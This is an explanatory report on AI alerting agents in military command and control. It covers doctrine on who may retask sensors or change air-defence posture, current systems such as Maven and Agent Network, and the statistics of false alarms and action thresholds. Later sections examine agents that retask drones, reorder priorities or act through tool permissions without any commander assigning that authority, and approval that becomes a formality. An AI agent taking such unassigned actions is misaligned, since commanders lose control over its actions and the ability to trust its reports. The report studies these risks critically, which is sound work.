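# Human oversight of AI alerting agents in military command

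## What alerting agents are and who holds authority today

An alerting agent is an AI system that monitors data feeds without being prompted, investigates anomalies and sends ranked alerts to people. Military versions monitor radar, imagery, intercepted signals, the positions of friendly forces, weather and logistics reports. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a white paper from Scale AI, an American company building such an agent, illustrates the problem these systems address with a carrier strike group passing through a crowded strait at night. Tankers broadcast out-of-date positions, fishing boats deliberately broadcast none, hostile drones fly just above the waves, a submarine may be near, and intercepted communications suggest a missile launch inland. In the worst case, alerts appear on every console and the crew misses the real threat.

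In this imaginary scene, an agent would compare feeds from the sensors the ships already carry and send the right people a prioritised alert with reasons attached. When one sensor detected a suspicious contact, the agent would also point other sensors at the same place, which is called cross-cueing. Unlike a ranked alert, which only provides information, sending a drone to look somewhere new is an order that someone in the force already has the authority to give.

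That authority is part of command and control, a commander's exercise of authority over forces. The commander sets the intent through command and adjusts through control as events unfold. Commanders depend on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which US Air Force doctrine defines as the activity that coordinates sensors, the systems that analyse what they collect, and the units that process and pass on the results. In Joint Doctrine Note 1/23, the UK Ministry of Defence defines an ISR asset as the lowest level of resource that a headquarters can task. The ministry counts foot patrols and social media searches as ISR capabilities, alongside ships, aircraft and satellites.

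Retasking means moving a sensor, aircraft or other asset from its assigned job to a new one. A posture change, such as putting missile crews on shorter notice or switching on a silent radar, alters a force's readiness, positioning or defensive settings without using force.

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated action. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene. A human off the loop sets limits beforehand and does not intervene. People use these terms loosely, especially "on the loop". Scale AI describes commanders on the loop in one passage as mission directors who provide oversight, and in another as deciding on higher-level courses of action that the system presents to them. The second role is still approval, but of larger sets of actions. Which arrangement suits which decision is disputed.

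### Who may redirect a sensor

British doctrine sets out how staff assign surveillance assets. Headquarters staff, subordinate units and neighbouring formations submit requests. Collection requirements staff check that the requester has the authority to ask, that no earlier or planned task already covers the question, and that the request is specific enough to satisfy. They rank the remaining requests by the commander's priorities and assign sensors in that order until the sensors run out, as they nearly always do. The task list then goes to collection operations managers, who plan the missions and issue the orders. On large operations, a joint board settles competing claims between the services.

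When an alert arrives while a drone is already on station, there is no time for this procedure, so staff use a shorter one that the ministry calls dynamic tasking. The requester sends a brief message in the "8-liner" format, usually over secure chat, to the people controlling the aircraft and to the collection operations staff. A manager with delegated powers weighs the new task against the commander's priorities, the current plan and the asset's capabilities, and decides. Standing procedures must state the limits of that manager's authority, when to escalate and to whom. Staff must record the decision.

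The manager therefore has to judge both how important the new contact is and what the force loses by looking at it. A drone that leaves its patrol to inspect one boat stops watching the others. Any software that retasks assets has to account for both or leave the decision to someone who can.

British planners can also fix some responses in advance by writing "contracts" or "actions on", which are steps a crew takes whenever it detects a particular event. A commander who allowed an agent to turn a camera in response to a given trigger would be extending that practice to software.

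In US forces, the joint force air component commander, who runs air operations for the whole force, is normally also responsible for surveillance, according to the US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019). A command element aboard an AWACS radar aircraft may exercise some of that commander's authority. It may scramble fighters and divert them in flight, but it may only recommend a change in the air-defence warning condition, which would change the alert state of everyone in the area.

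### Who sets air-defence posture

Air-defence doctrine divides authority over posture among several levels of command. Joint Publication 3-01, *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, sets out the system used by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the 2017 edition, the joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, appoints an area air defence commander, normally the component commander with the most air and missile defence capability. The area commander writes the defence plan, the joint force commander approves it, and in a large theatre regional and sector commanders carry it out. Some details may have changed since then, because the Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition on 6 April 2023, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

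The US Air Force's non-binding advisory *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists three tools these commanders use to manage the battle: air defence warning conditions, weapons control status and fire control orders. The warning condition indicates how likely an attack is. According to the Army Study Guide, an unofficial copy of Army training material, white means an attack is improbable, yellow means it is probable, and red means it is imminent or under way.

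Weapons control status governs when crews may fire. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly. A move from tight to free therefore allows crews to fire at any unidentified aircraft in the area, including a civilian one with a faulty transponder. This is a posture change, made before anyone fires, but it can affect which aircraft are shot at later.

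Planners also set readiness states. For weapons, these specify how many must be ready and how quickly. For sensors, they specify how many minutes a sensor has to begin transmitting, because some radars stay silent before hostilities to avoid interference or respect a host nation's wishes.

US doctrine places three separate authorities between noticing a contact and shooting at it: the authority to identify, to commit and to engage. Committing means preparing to engage, for example by sending a fighter to intercept the contact or telling a missile battery to track it.

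| Decision | Who normally holds it | How far down it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a contact as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown | Area air defence commander, under a policy the joint force commander approves | Tactical commanders able to do it in real time |
| Commit forces against a contact | Area air defence commander | Regional or sector commander |
| Engage | Joint force commander, who normally delegates to the area air defence commander | Short-range units for drones and cruise missiles; missile batteries for ballistic missiles; usually no lower than sector commander for aircraft |
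| Change warning condition, weapons control status or fire control orders | Area air defence commander, or a qualified regional or sector commander | Tactical level |

Permission to commit never implies permission to engage, even where one unit holds both. As a conflict goes on, the joint force commander may delegate commit authority to regional or sector commanders while keeping engagement authority at a higher level. According to the Joint Chiefs, this is meant to prevent a lower-level command from escalating inadvertently. The precaution is incomplete because a fighter turning to intercept or a radar starting to track is already a signal to the opposing pilot. Much of what an alerting agent might prompt, short of firing, is visible action of this kind.

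The Joint Chiefs describe three modes of control for some ground-based missile units, which resemble the three positions around the loop. Under centralised control, the unit asks permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, a higher headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only in exceptional cases. A unit operates autonomously when it loses all communications, and its commander then takes full responsibility under the existing rules. "Autonomous" here describes an officer cut off from headquarters, not a machine acting alone.

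Machines already take one of these steps. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can identify contacts automatically. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this saves time in a crowded sky but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or protection for an enemy aircraft.

A watch officer is likely to be the person who reads an alert overnight, and a watch officer's formal powers are narrow. In US air defence, the fire control watch officer passes the commander's firing orders and guidance to the firing units, coordinates engagements of ballistic missiles, and advises the commander on how a broken weapon or a changed order would affect the defence. These duties do not include changing the weapons status on the officer's own judgement, though a commander may delegate more authority. A control and reporting centre, the ground radar and control unit below the air operations centre,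 has wider powers. It can order fighters to scramble, and the area air defence commander may give it engagement authority.

Under these rules, different alerts in the strait would go to different people. A carrier strike group usually provides its own air defence, under an air and missile defence commander within the group, and every unit commander keeps the right and obligation of self-defence. A ship's captain could therefore act at once on an alert about an attacking drone. An alert about a missile launch inland might call for a higher warning condition across the theatre. Officers well outside the group would make that decision, even if both alerts were ranked at the top of the same screen.

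### Systems in use, announced and in development

Scale AI traces alerting agents back to Britain's Dowding system of 1940. Radar operators reported contacts to an underground filter room, staff there merged the reports and plotted them on a map, and headquarters used the verified plots to send up fighters. The system's American descendant, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), supported North America's air defences with a 250-ton IBM computer from the late 1950s to the early 1980s.

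US headquarters now use the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that brings separate military systems and intelligence sources into one interface. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the platform from the wider Maven programme, which also includes software that recognises targets in imagery. That software is one of the platform's many feeds.

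Maven spread quickly after a poor start. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the first test by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps needed 20 people using Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. CSIS later estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

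The Pentagon signed the contract in May 2024 for $480 million, initially to cover five combatant commands, and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later (DefenseScoop, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command used the system by March 2026. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it steadier funding (DefenseScoop, 2026).

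Maven is best understood as a decision-support system, which is how Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco classify it. Such systems take in many kinds of data, produce information suited to each user's role, and automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision. One of their examples is a tool that highlights unusual adversary behaviour for a combatant commander, assesses the risk and suggests responses. This is close to alerting, but they use it to illustrate the category and do not say that Maven does it today. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about targeting staff and does not show how well Maven would warn of a surprise.

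The Pentagon moved more directly towards alerting agents on 25 June 2026, when it launched Agent Network. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) announced the project in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Agent Network builds on technology from Palantir and from Lumbra, a smaller firm that makes software for coordinating agents.

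The department promises that Agent Network does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The first promise covers targeting but does not mention retasking a drone or raising a warning condition. The second comes without any account of who approves what, or when. Lisbeth Perez, of the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that the department framed the network as keeping humans "in supervisory roles", which sounds more like a person on the loop than one who approves each action. The project will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department describes the agents' scanning in the present tense, but the time savings and rigorous testing in the future tense. It gives no test results and no example of a command using the network, so the announcement is better evidence that a project has begun than that a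 system works.

In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme was less confident about control. The official said many offices are beginning to deploy agents and letting staff build their own. Tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge, the official said, and governing them all will be nearly impossible.

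Scale AI's product, "Agentic Alerting", matches the definition of an alerting agent most closely but has the least public documentation. The company's white paper calls for faster military adoption of the kind of system it sells and includes recommendations to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Its executive summary presents agentic AI as ready to help commanders today, but the body describes Agentic Alerting as in development and due online in the near future. Scale AI can cite a prototype contract and testing at two commands for Thunderforge, its companion planning tool, but the case study on alerting reports no test results and names no users.

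Scale AI's case study also blurs the line between advising and acting. In one passage the agents automatically adjust where sensors focus and enable rapid changes in defence posture, which could mean that people make the changes in posture. In another the system itself "optimizes defensive postures" and retasks assets to close blind spots. Under the doctrine above, those decisions belong to a collection operations manager or an air defence commander, and Scale AI does not explain how the software would obtain their authority.

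The paper's best-known promise to operators, in the same case study, is that agents will provide insight instead of a barrage of notifications, "shifting operators from managing backlogs to managing decisions". Scale AI is selling the product, which is unfinished, and publishes no measurements of operators' work to support the claim. If the agent moves the sensors before its alert arrives, it has already made one of those decisions for the operator.

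## How an agent turns sensor data into a ranked alert

By the time an operator reads an alert, the agent has detected something unusual, pointed other sensors at it, merged their reports, ranked the result, written an explanation and chosen who should see it. At each step the software makes a choice on its own, within rules its designers wrote. Scale AI describes these steps for Agentic Alerting but publishes few of the calculations behind them. Civilian research on ship tracking, computer security and medical testing supplies much of the missing detail.

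### Detecting something unusual

Detection starts from a baseline, a model of normal activity. In Scale AI's design, small programs at the sensors watch for vibrations, heat or radio signals that depart from this baseline. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) describes a research system that does this for ships. It uses the Automatic Identification System (AIS), over which ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. The software predicts each ship's position from its recent track and flags the ship when its reported position differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. It also flags a place when a new satellite image differs enough from the average of earlier ones.

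Designers have to decide what counts as abnormal. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five behaviours that ship detectors look for: leaving a route, unexpected activity, reaching port late, passing close to another vessel and entering a prohibited zone. An honest crew could do any of these. Public AIS data carry no labels saying which voyages were abnormal, so designers can't simply learn the answer from past records. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) instead defines three types of anomaly with equations and labels the data accordingly. One type is a sudden jump in a ship's reported position with no matching change in speed or course, which the paper attributes to the sensor. A detector built this way finds the anomalies its designers defined, including some caused by faulty equipment.

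US forces already use software for this step. According to the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's part of Maven directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity in near real-time". The software determines which contacts cross the threshold, and nobody sees the others unless someone is also watching the raw feed.

Staff can narrow a detector further after it enters service. In computer security, analysts who tire of a recurring false alarm add an exclusion, an instruction not to alert in that circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after analysts added them. An exclusion is easy to add while the false alarms are arriving, but removing it means finding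 out why it was there and whether the reason still holds, and nobody has that job. A naval equivalent might be an instruction to ignore boats without transponders near a fishing harbour. It would spare the watch many useless alerts, but it would probably still be in force after the fishing season ended.

### Cueing other sensors and merging their reports

A weak detection rarely justifies an alert, so the agent looks for better evidence. In Scale AI's example of cross-cueing, a ground sensor picks up a vibration and passes the coordinates to a coordinating agent, which orders a high-resolution camera or a drone to look there. The network can watch a wide area this way while keeping its best sensors for suspicious places. The agent may also predict where a moving target is going and turn cameras towards that spot in advance.

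Scale AI's other accounts also differ on whether a person approves the use of the better sensor. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's blog, the first sensor "instantly tasks" the better one. In *The Agentic Coalition* (Scale AI, 2026), a later paper for NATO and EU readers, the agent in the main example only recommends the cross-cue.

The agent also chooses which sensor to move. Weissman and colleagues automate this choice completely. Their software turns each flag into an imaging request with a place, a time window, technical requirements and a value that changes over time. For instance, the value of photographing a moving ship might fall by the hour as the forecast of its position gets less accurate. A scheduler then looks for the set of requests with the highest total value that the satellites can fit in, and no person reviews the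 requests it leaves out.

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected loss from the best decision without an observation, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it. An observation has value only if it could change the decision. If a commander would raise the warning condition whatever a drone saw, there is no reason to send the drone. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, traces the value of information to the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025), a study of network defence, finds that sensing helps most when the defender is very uncertain and loses value as the defender becomes more confident of an intrusion.

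Scale AI uses the term differently. Its agents assign an "Information Value" to data and set priorities by how important an event seems. Ranking contacts by importance can produce a different order from ranking them by value of information. Suppose one boat is plainly attacking and another is behaving oddly. The attacker is more important, but the crew already knows enough to respond to it, so the drone might do more good over the second boat.

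An accurate observation can also make a decision worse. Xu gives the example of a driver who sees a truck in the next lane slow down and moves into the gap, not realizing that the truck braked because a hidden car was cutting in. A driver who had not noticed the truck would have stayed in lane and been safe. The first driver failed to consider what the truck's braking implied about things out of sight.

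The agent has to combine the data from its sensors, which engineers call fusion. *NavEYE* (2026) describes one method for ships. The software first pairs radar tracks with AIS reports that appear to come from the same vessel. Depending on which sources are available, it then either combines them using weights that depend on distance or joins broken pieces of track, giving less weight to older data. Finally, it matches the merged tracks to objects in camera images.

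When the software merges sensor reports, it decides which ones describe the same object and how far to trust each source. If it wrongly pairs a small boat's radar return with a nearby tanker's AIS transponder signal, the boat no longer appears as a separate track. If radar and AIS put a ship in slightly different places, averaging may place the merged track between them, and an operator who sees only that track will not know that the sources disagreed.

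Scale AI argues that existing fusion software follows fixed rules while its own agents can apply judgement, but it publishes no comparison of the two. An agent assessing an odd sonar contact might weigh shipping traffic, earlier detections and intelligence reports before deciding whether it matters. Adversaries can falsify the data used in any of these steps, and Scale AI says militaries should test agents under conditions that include spoofed and manipulated data.

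### Ranking, summarising and sending

Weissman and colleagues publish their ranking formula. Each flagged ship gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = α × (1 − threshold ÷ prediction error) + (1 − α) × urgency

Deviation rises as the ship strays further from its predicted position. Urgency is higher when the software can forecast the ship's position only a short time ahead, because a delayed photograph would probably miss the ship. The designer chooses α, the weight on deviation, to suit the application.

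Changing α can reverse the order of a list. Suppose one hypothetical ship has a deviation term of 0.8 and an urgency of 0.3, and a second has 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.7, the first ship scores 0.65 and the second 0.38. With α at 0.3, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.62, so the second ranks higher. An operator who saw only the finished list could not tell that the order depended on a setting. The formula also has no term for hostile intent or likely damage, so a tanker with a broken rudder could score highly, and a saboteur who kept to the shipping lane would never enter the list.

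A British-led system called Nordic Warden already scores ships by risk. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the ten-nation force activated it after reported damage to the Estlink2 cable in the Baltic. The software uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk from each vessel entering any of 22 areas of interest, including parts of the English Channel and the Baltic. Staff have also registered specific ships from Russia's shadow fleet, the tankers it uses to get round sanctions, for close monitoring. When the system finds a possible risk, it tracks the ship in real time and immediately sends a warning to member nations and NATO allies. The government does not explain how the software calculates risk, how often its warnings are right or whether anyone checks them before they are sent.

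Ranking also affects which data the agent keeps. Remote posts and ships at sea often cannot transmit everything their sensors collect. In Scale AI's design, when several sensors trigger at once, the agent gives the highest-ranked event a better frame rate and resolution while "dropping or summarizing data from less critical areas". It also summarises activity it classifies as routine.

If the agent ranks a real threat low early on, it then sends a coarser picture of that area, or a sentence saying that traffic is normal, which leaves people with less information to catch the mistake. They can recover the detail only if the sensor keeps its raw recordings, and Scale AI does not say whether it does. An operator at least needs to know when an area looks quiet because the agent stopped sending video from it.

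The agent then writes its reasons. In Weissman and colleagues' system, one model finds objects in the satellite image and another writes captions. The software compares the results with older images and other data and compiles a report. It can also request more images based on what it finds, so a mistaken description may send the next satellite to the wrong place. The agent has to choose which evidence to include, and a report might mention a ship's sudden turn but leave out the storm that explains it. Readers may also trust an alert more when it gives reasons, whatever their quality.

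Some machine-written intelligence is already sent out without a person preparing it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* that the agency gives such products a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", meaning geospatial intelligence. Software also fills in the label, which shows a commander whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or both, but not how often that machine is wrong. Whitworth said a human may need to double-check a model's output when it is used for warning and targeting.

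The last step is to route the alert. Scale AI promises to send alerts to "the right echelons", meaning levels of command, without explaining how an agent would identify them. Its NATO paper gives a more specific example, in which a British array on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and the UK detects something. The agent combines the available feeds, removes classified details about the sensor, and sends NATO Maritime Command an alert stating what the threat is, where it is heading and how certain the agent is.

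Removing those details solves a problem, since allies often cannot share what their sensors can do. But it may prevent the recipient from telling whether two alerts rest on the same evidence. If two nations' agents both drew on the British array, the command could mistake one detection for two.

People have handled this step at NGA. In remarks NGA published in 2024, Whitworth described an operations centre that evaluates new imagery overnight and decides what to pass to commanders around the world. The officer on duty has the authority to do this without consulting the agency's leaders, and the centre can give verbal warnings within seconds or minutes. An agent that routes alerts by itself would take over that officer's judgement about who needs to know.

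### How many alerts are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. In a hypothetical example, a force sees 2,000 contacts a day, of which 2 are threats. Its detector catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

On an average day the detector correctly flags 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 threats. It also flags 1,998 × 0.02, or about 40, harmless contacts. That makes about 42 alerts, of which 4.5% are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of probabilities:

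P(threat given alert) = (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

The 0.001 is the base rate, the share of contacts that are threats. Catching every threat would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 4.8%. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 8.7%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful a computer intrusion detector can be. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for about two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

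Measurements from working security centres support his concern. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, according to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's summary. Military threats may be more or less common. No public source gives equivalent figures for a military alerting agent, so a buyer cannot yet work out what share of such an agent's alerts would be real.

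Cross-cueing is meant to improve these odds. Suppose a second sensor checks all 42 alerts, confirming 95% of the threats and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless contacts. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it confirms 1.8 threats and 2 false alarms a day. About 47% of the confirmed alerts are then real threats.

The improvement depends heavily on that independence. A radar and a camera might both misclassify the same fishing boat as an attack craft because it is small, fast and heading for the ship. If half of the first detector's false alarms always trigger the second sensor too, and the other half trigger it 5% of the time, about 21 false alarms remain and only 8% of the confirmed alerts are real.

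| Illustrative case | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1.9 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Confirmed by an independent second sensor | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Confirmed by a second sensor that half the false alarms also fool | 1.8 | 21 | 8% |

Requiring confirmation also increases the number of missed threats. The detector alone misses one every ten days on average. If the force discards every alert that the second sensor fails to confirm, it misses about one every five days.

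Adding more feeds does not necessarily help either. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks each person in a city against 1,000 suspicious attributes, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. If the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 attributes, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, even though the chance of matching any particular 15 is practically zero. Pollanen argues that correlations between attributes make such systems even more fragile.

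An agent that searches every available feed for something that supports a suspicion will usually find it if there are enough feeds. Sending a particular drone to check a contact is a much stronger test, because the drone may find no support for the suspicion. An alert that cites three supporting sources would be more informative if it also stated how many sources the agent had searched.

### When to notify and when to act

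How likely must a threat be before the force responds? The answer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Call the probability of a threat p, the cost of a false alarm C_f and the cost of a miss C_m. Responding is a mistake if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Doing nothing is a mistake if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Responding is therefore better when

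(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* attributes it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a decision-maker would be indifferent between treating and not treating. The threshold someone chooses also shows how they weigh the two possible errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, if an agent alerts only when the probability of an attack is above 50%, a commander can infer that its settings treat a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm.

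A needless message wastes a minute of an officer's attention, while a needless change in posture might reveal a silent radar or alarm an opponent. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless message, the agent should notify someone whenever p exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful as a needless change in posture, the force should change posture only when p exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The two actions therefore need separate thresholds. At 4.5%, most of the 42 alerts in the example justify a message but not a change in posture.

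The second sensor matters because it can move an alert above the threshold for acting. Confirmation from an independent sensor raises the probability to 47%, which is enough to act, but confirmation from a sensor that makes many of the same mistakes raises it to only 8%, which is too low. An agent that wrongly assumed the sensors were independent would therefore recommend acting when it should not. If an independent second sensor fails to confirm an alert, the probability is still about 0.25%. That is above the threshold for notifying, so the agent should move the alert down the list but keep it visible.

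The value of cross-cueing can be calculated from the same losses, 1 for a wrong action and 10 for a missed threat. Ignoring all 42 alerts would mean a loss of 19 a day, because 1.9 of them are real. Acting on all of them would mean a loss of about 40, so without more information it is better to wait. With the independent sensor, the force can act only on confirmed alerts, which reduces the daily loss to about 3, from two wrong actions and an occasional missed threat. The value of information is therefore 19 − 3 = 16 a day, or about 0.38 for each alert checked. Retasking the sensor makes sense if the resulting loss, including the risk from whatever the sensor stops watching, is less than that.

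With the sensor that shares the detector's mistakes, acting on confirmed alerts would cost about 22 a day, compared with 19 for ignoring all alerts. The best policy is therefore to disregard the second sensor, so its value for this decision is zero. A force that treated it as independent and acted on its confirmations would be worse off than if it had never consulted it, as in the case of Xu's truck.

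Real decisions need a fuller version of the rule. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting an irregular heartbeat, also counts the losses from correct decisions. This matters for posture because a correct response may prevent only some of the damage. In the example, if putting missile crews on short notice would prevent half the harm from an attack, the benefit of acting falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%. The simple rule also assumes that every false alarm does equal harm, but the fortieth message of a night may do more harm than the first because it distracts an officer who is already behind.

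The rule also needs real probabilities. If an agent gives 100 contacts a 10% chance of being threats, about 10 of them should turn out to be threats. Statisticians call such estimates calibrated. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) warns that threshold methods assume perfect calibration, which real models are unlikely to have. Weissman and colleagues' priority score is not a probability, so a score of 0.65 does not mean a 65% chance. Scale AI's Atlantic example includes a certainty figure with each alert, but the company does not say how it would check that figure. Checking would be hard for very rare attacks, because there would be few real cases to compare with the estimates.

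Scale AI says its thresholds are "tunable", which leaves open who tunes them. Speaking at a centre where NGA staff work with the Space Force and the agency that runs US spy satellites, Whitworth said people need a place to "sit, discuss priorities, set thresholds", according to NGA. Through those discussions, a commander's view of how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms can shape the thresholds. Without them, the supplier's default setting determines that balance.

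It can also make sense to set two thresholds for the same action and have a person decide the cases between them. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives such thresholds for medical screening by adding the cost of a human review. Software dismisses cases below the lower threshold, acts on those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. Using the costs above, if a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong action, a person should decide every case between 1% and 90%. All three kinds of alert in the table fall inside that range. The range shrinks as the cost of review, including delay, rises, and it disappears when a review costs about nine-tenths as much as a wrong action. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. A tired watch officer will make some, so the true range is narrower.

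## Who decides: dividing authority between agent and commander

Comparing the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm shows when a force should respond to an alert, but not who may respond. By the time an officer reads the alert, the agent has already picked sensors, set priorities and chosen recipients. Staff members used to make those choices under delegated authority.

### Four stages of automation

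In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that automation can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A smoke alarm automates the first two and leaves the rest to whoever hears it, while a sprinkler system automates all four. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on this division in examining whether armed forces can test agents well enough to rely on them.

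An alerting agent does some work at every stage:

| Stage | What the agent does | Who normally holds the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Watches feeds and asks for more data | Collection staff, under the commander's priorities |
| Analysing it | Merges reports, flags anomalies and estimates risk | Intelligence staff; for aircraft, whoever holds identification authority |
| Choosing an action | Ranks alerts, selects a sensor and may recommend a change in posture | Collection operations manager for sensors; air defence commander for posture |
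| Carrying it out | Sends the alert and, in some designs, moves the sensor | The same manager or commander, through the crews |

Retasking a drone is hard to classify because a watch officer who wants a closer look at a boat sees it as acquiring information, while the drone's crew and anyone relying on its patrol see it as an action. An agent that cues a drone by itself has therefore gone through all four stages: it has detected something, assessed it, chosen a sensor and moved it. The officer starts analysing, choosing and acting only when the results arrive. A commander could approve every change in posture without approving any of the sensor movements that made those changes look necessary.

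Changes in posture are easier to assign to a stage, at least in principle. If the agent recommends switching on a silent radar and an officer gives the order, the agent has helped to choose the action and a person has taken it. If the agent switches the radar on itself, it has both chosen and acted. A supplier's promise of a human in the loop therefore means little until the supplier specifies which stage the human controls.

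### Decisions nobody assigned

The command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes describe any system of command by who may decide what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. They call the first the allocation of decision rights. Richard and colleagues argue that introducing an agent changes all three, often without anyone in the organisation deciding to change them.

In one of their scenarios, which is close to the strait, an agent maintains a shared picture for a group of ships by combining surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. It decides which platforms to query based on where it judges the picture has gaps. A commander can reason only from the information available, so whoever selects the sources also limits what the commander can consider. Collection staff used to select them under stated priorities. Now the agent finds the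 gaps and decides how to fill them, although nobody ordered that transfer of authority.

The same thing can happen when an agent reorders priorities. In another scenario, a system that coordinates several levels of command changes its priorities as the situation develops, and each change causes retasking lower down. Adjusting to events is part of control, so the system has taken over some of the commander's role by default. A commander who sees only the new list cannot tell whether the agent responded to fresh intelligence or misread the commander's intent, because either could produce the same list.

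Software permissions can also give an agent authority that no commander meant it to have. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. The software handles both as the same kind of transaction, so connections that allow it to make the first also allow it to make the second. In practice, the agent's authority extends to whatever its tools can do, unless someone has written a narrower limit into them.

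A formal right of approval can become meaningless if officers would approve bad recommendations as well as good ones. Richard and colleagues argue that if officers approve nearly every recommendation, the system is effectively making the decisions. That goes a little too far, because a high approval rate alone doesn't show that officers have lost authority. A reviewer who checks 100 good recommendations and approves them all has still made those decisions.

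Agents also change which staff officers talk to each other and what they know. When one program combines the work of several others, it replaces conversations in which officers would have noticed that their plans assumed different timetables. When an agent carries its memory from one watch to the next, the relieving officer receives the agent's inferences mixed in with its observations.

One reasonable objection is that "decision right" stops being a useful term if it covers every influence on a commander. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that a system that only displays a picture influences the commander's thinking, but so does every other piece of information. A radar's scan pattern and a staff officer's choice of slides also determine what a commander sees, and few people would call the radar a decision-maker.

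The objection works for an agent that rearranges a screen but leaves the underlying data accessible. It is weaker when the agent uses up something scarce, such as a drone's time. Under British procedure, a manager decides where a drone goes, within written limits. When software makes that decision without such limits, no named person holds the authority any longer.

How often this happens is unknown. Richard and colleagues invented their scenarios to illustrate the argument. Their evidence is about a dozen interviews and 240 testing practices that they extracted from 26 documents. It shows a good deal about how Western militaries say they test AI, but includes no measurements of authority shifting in a working headquarters.

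### How much to delegate

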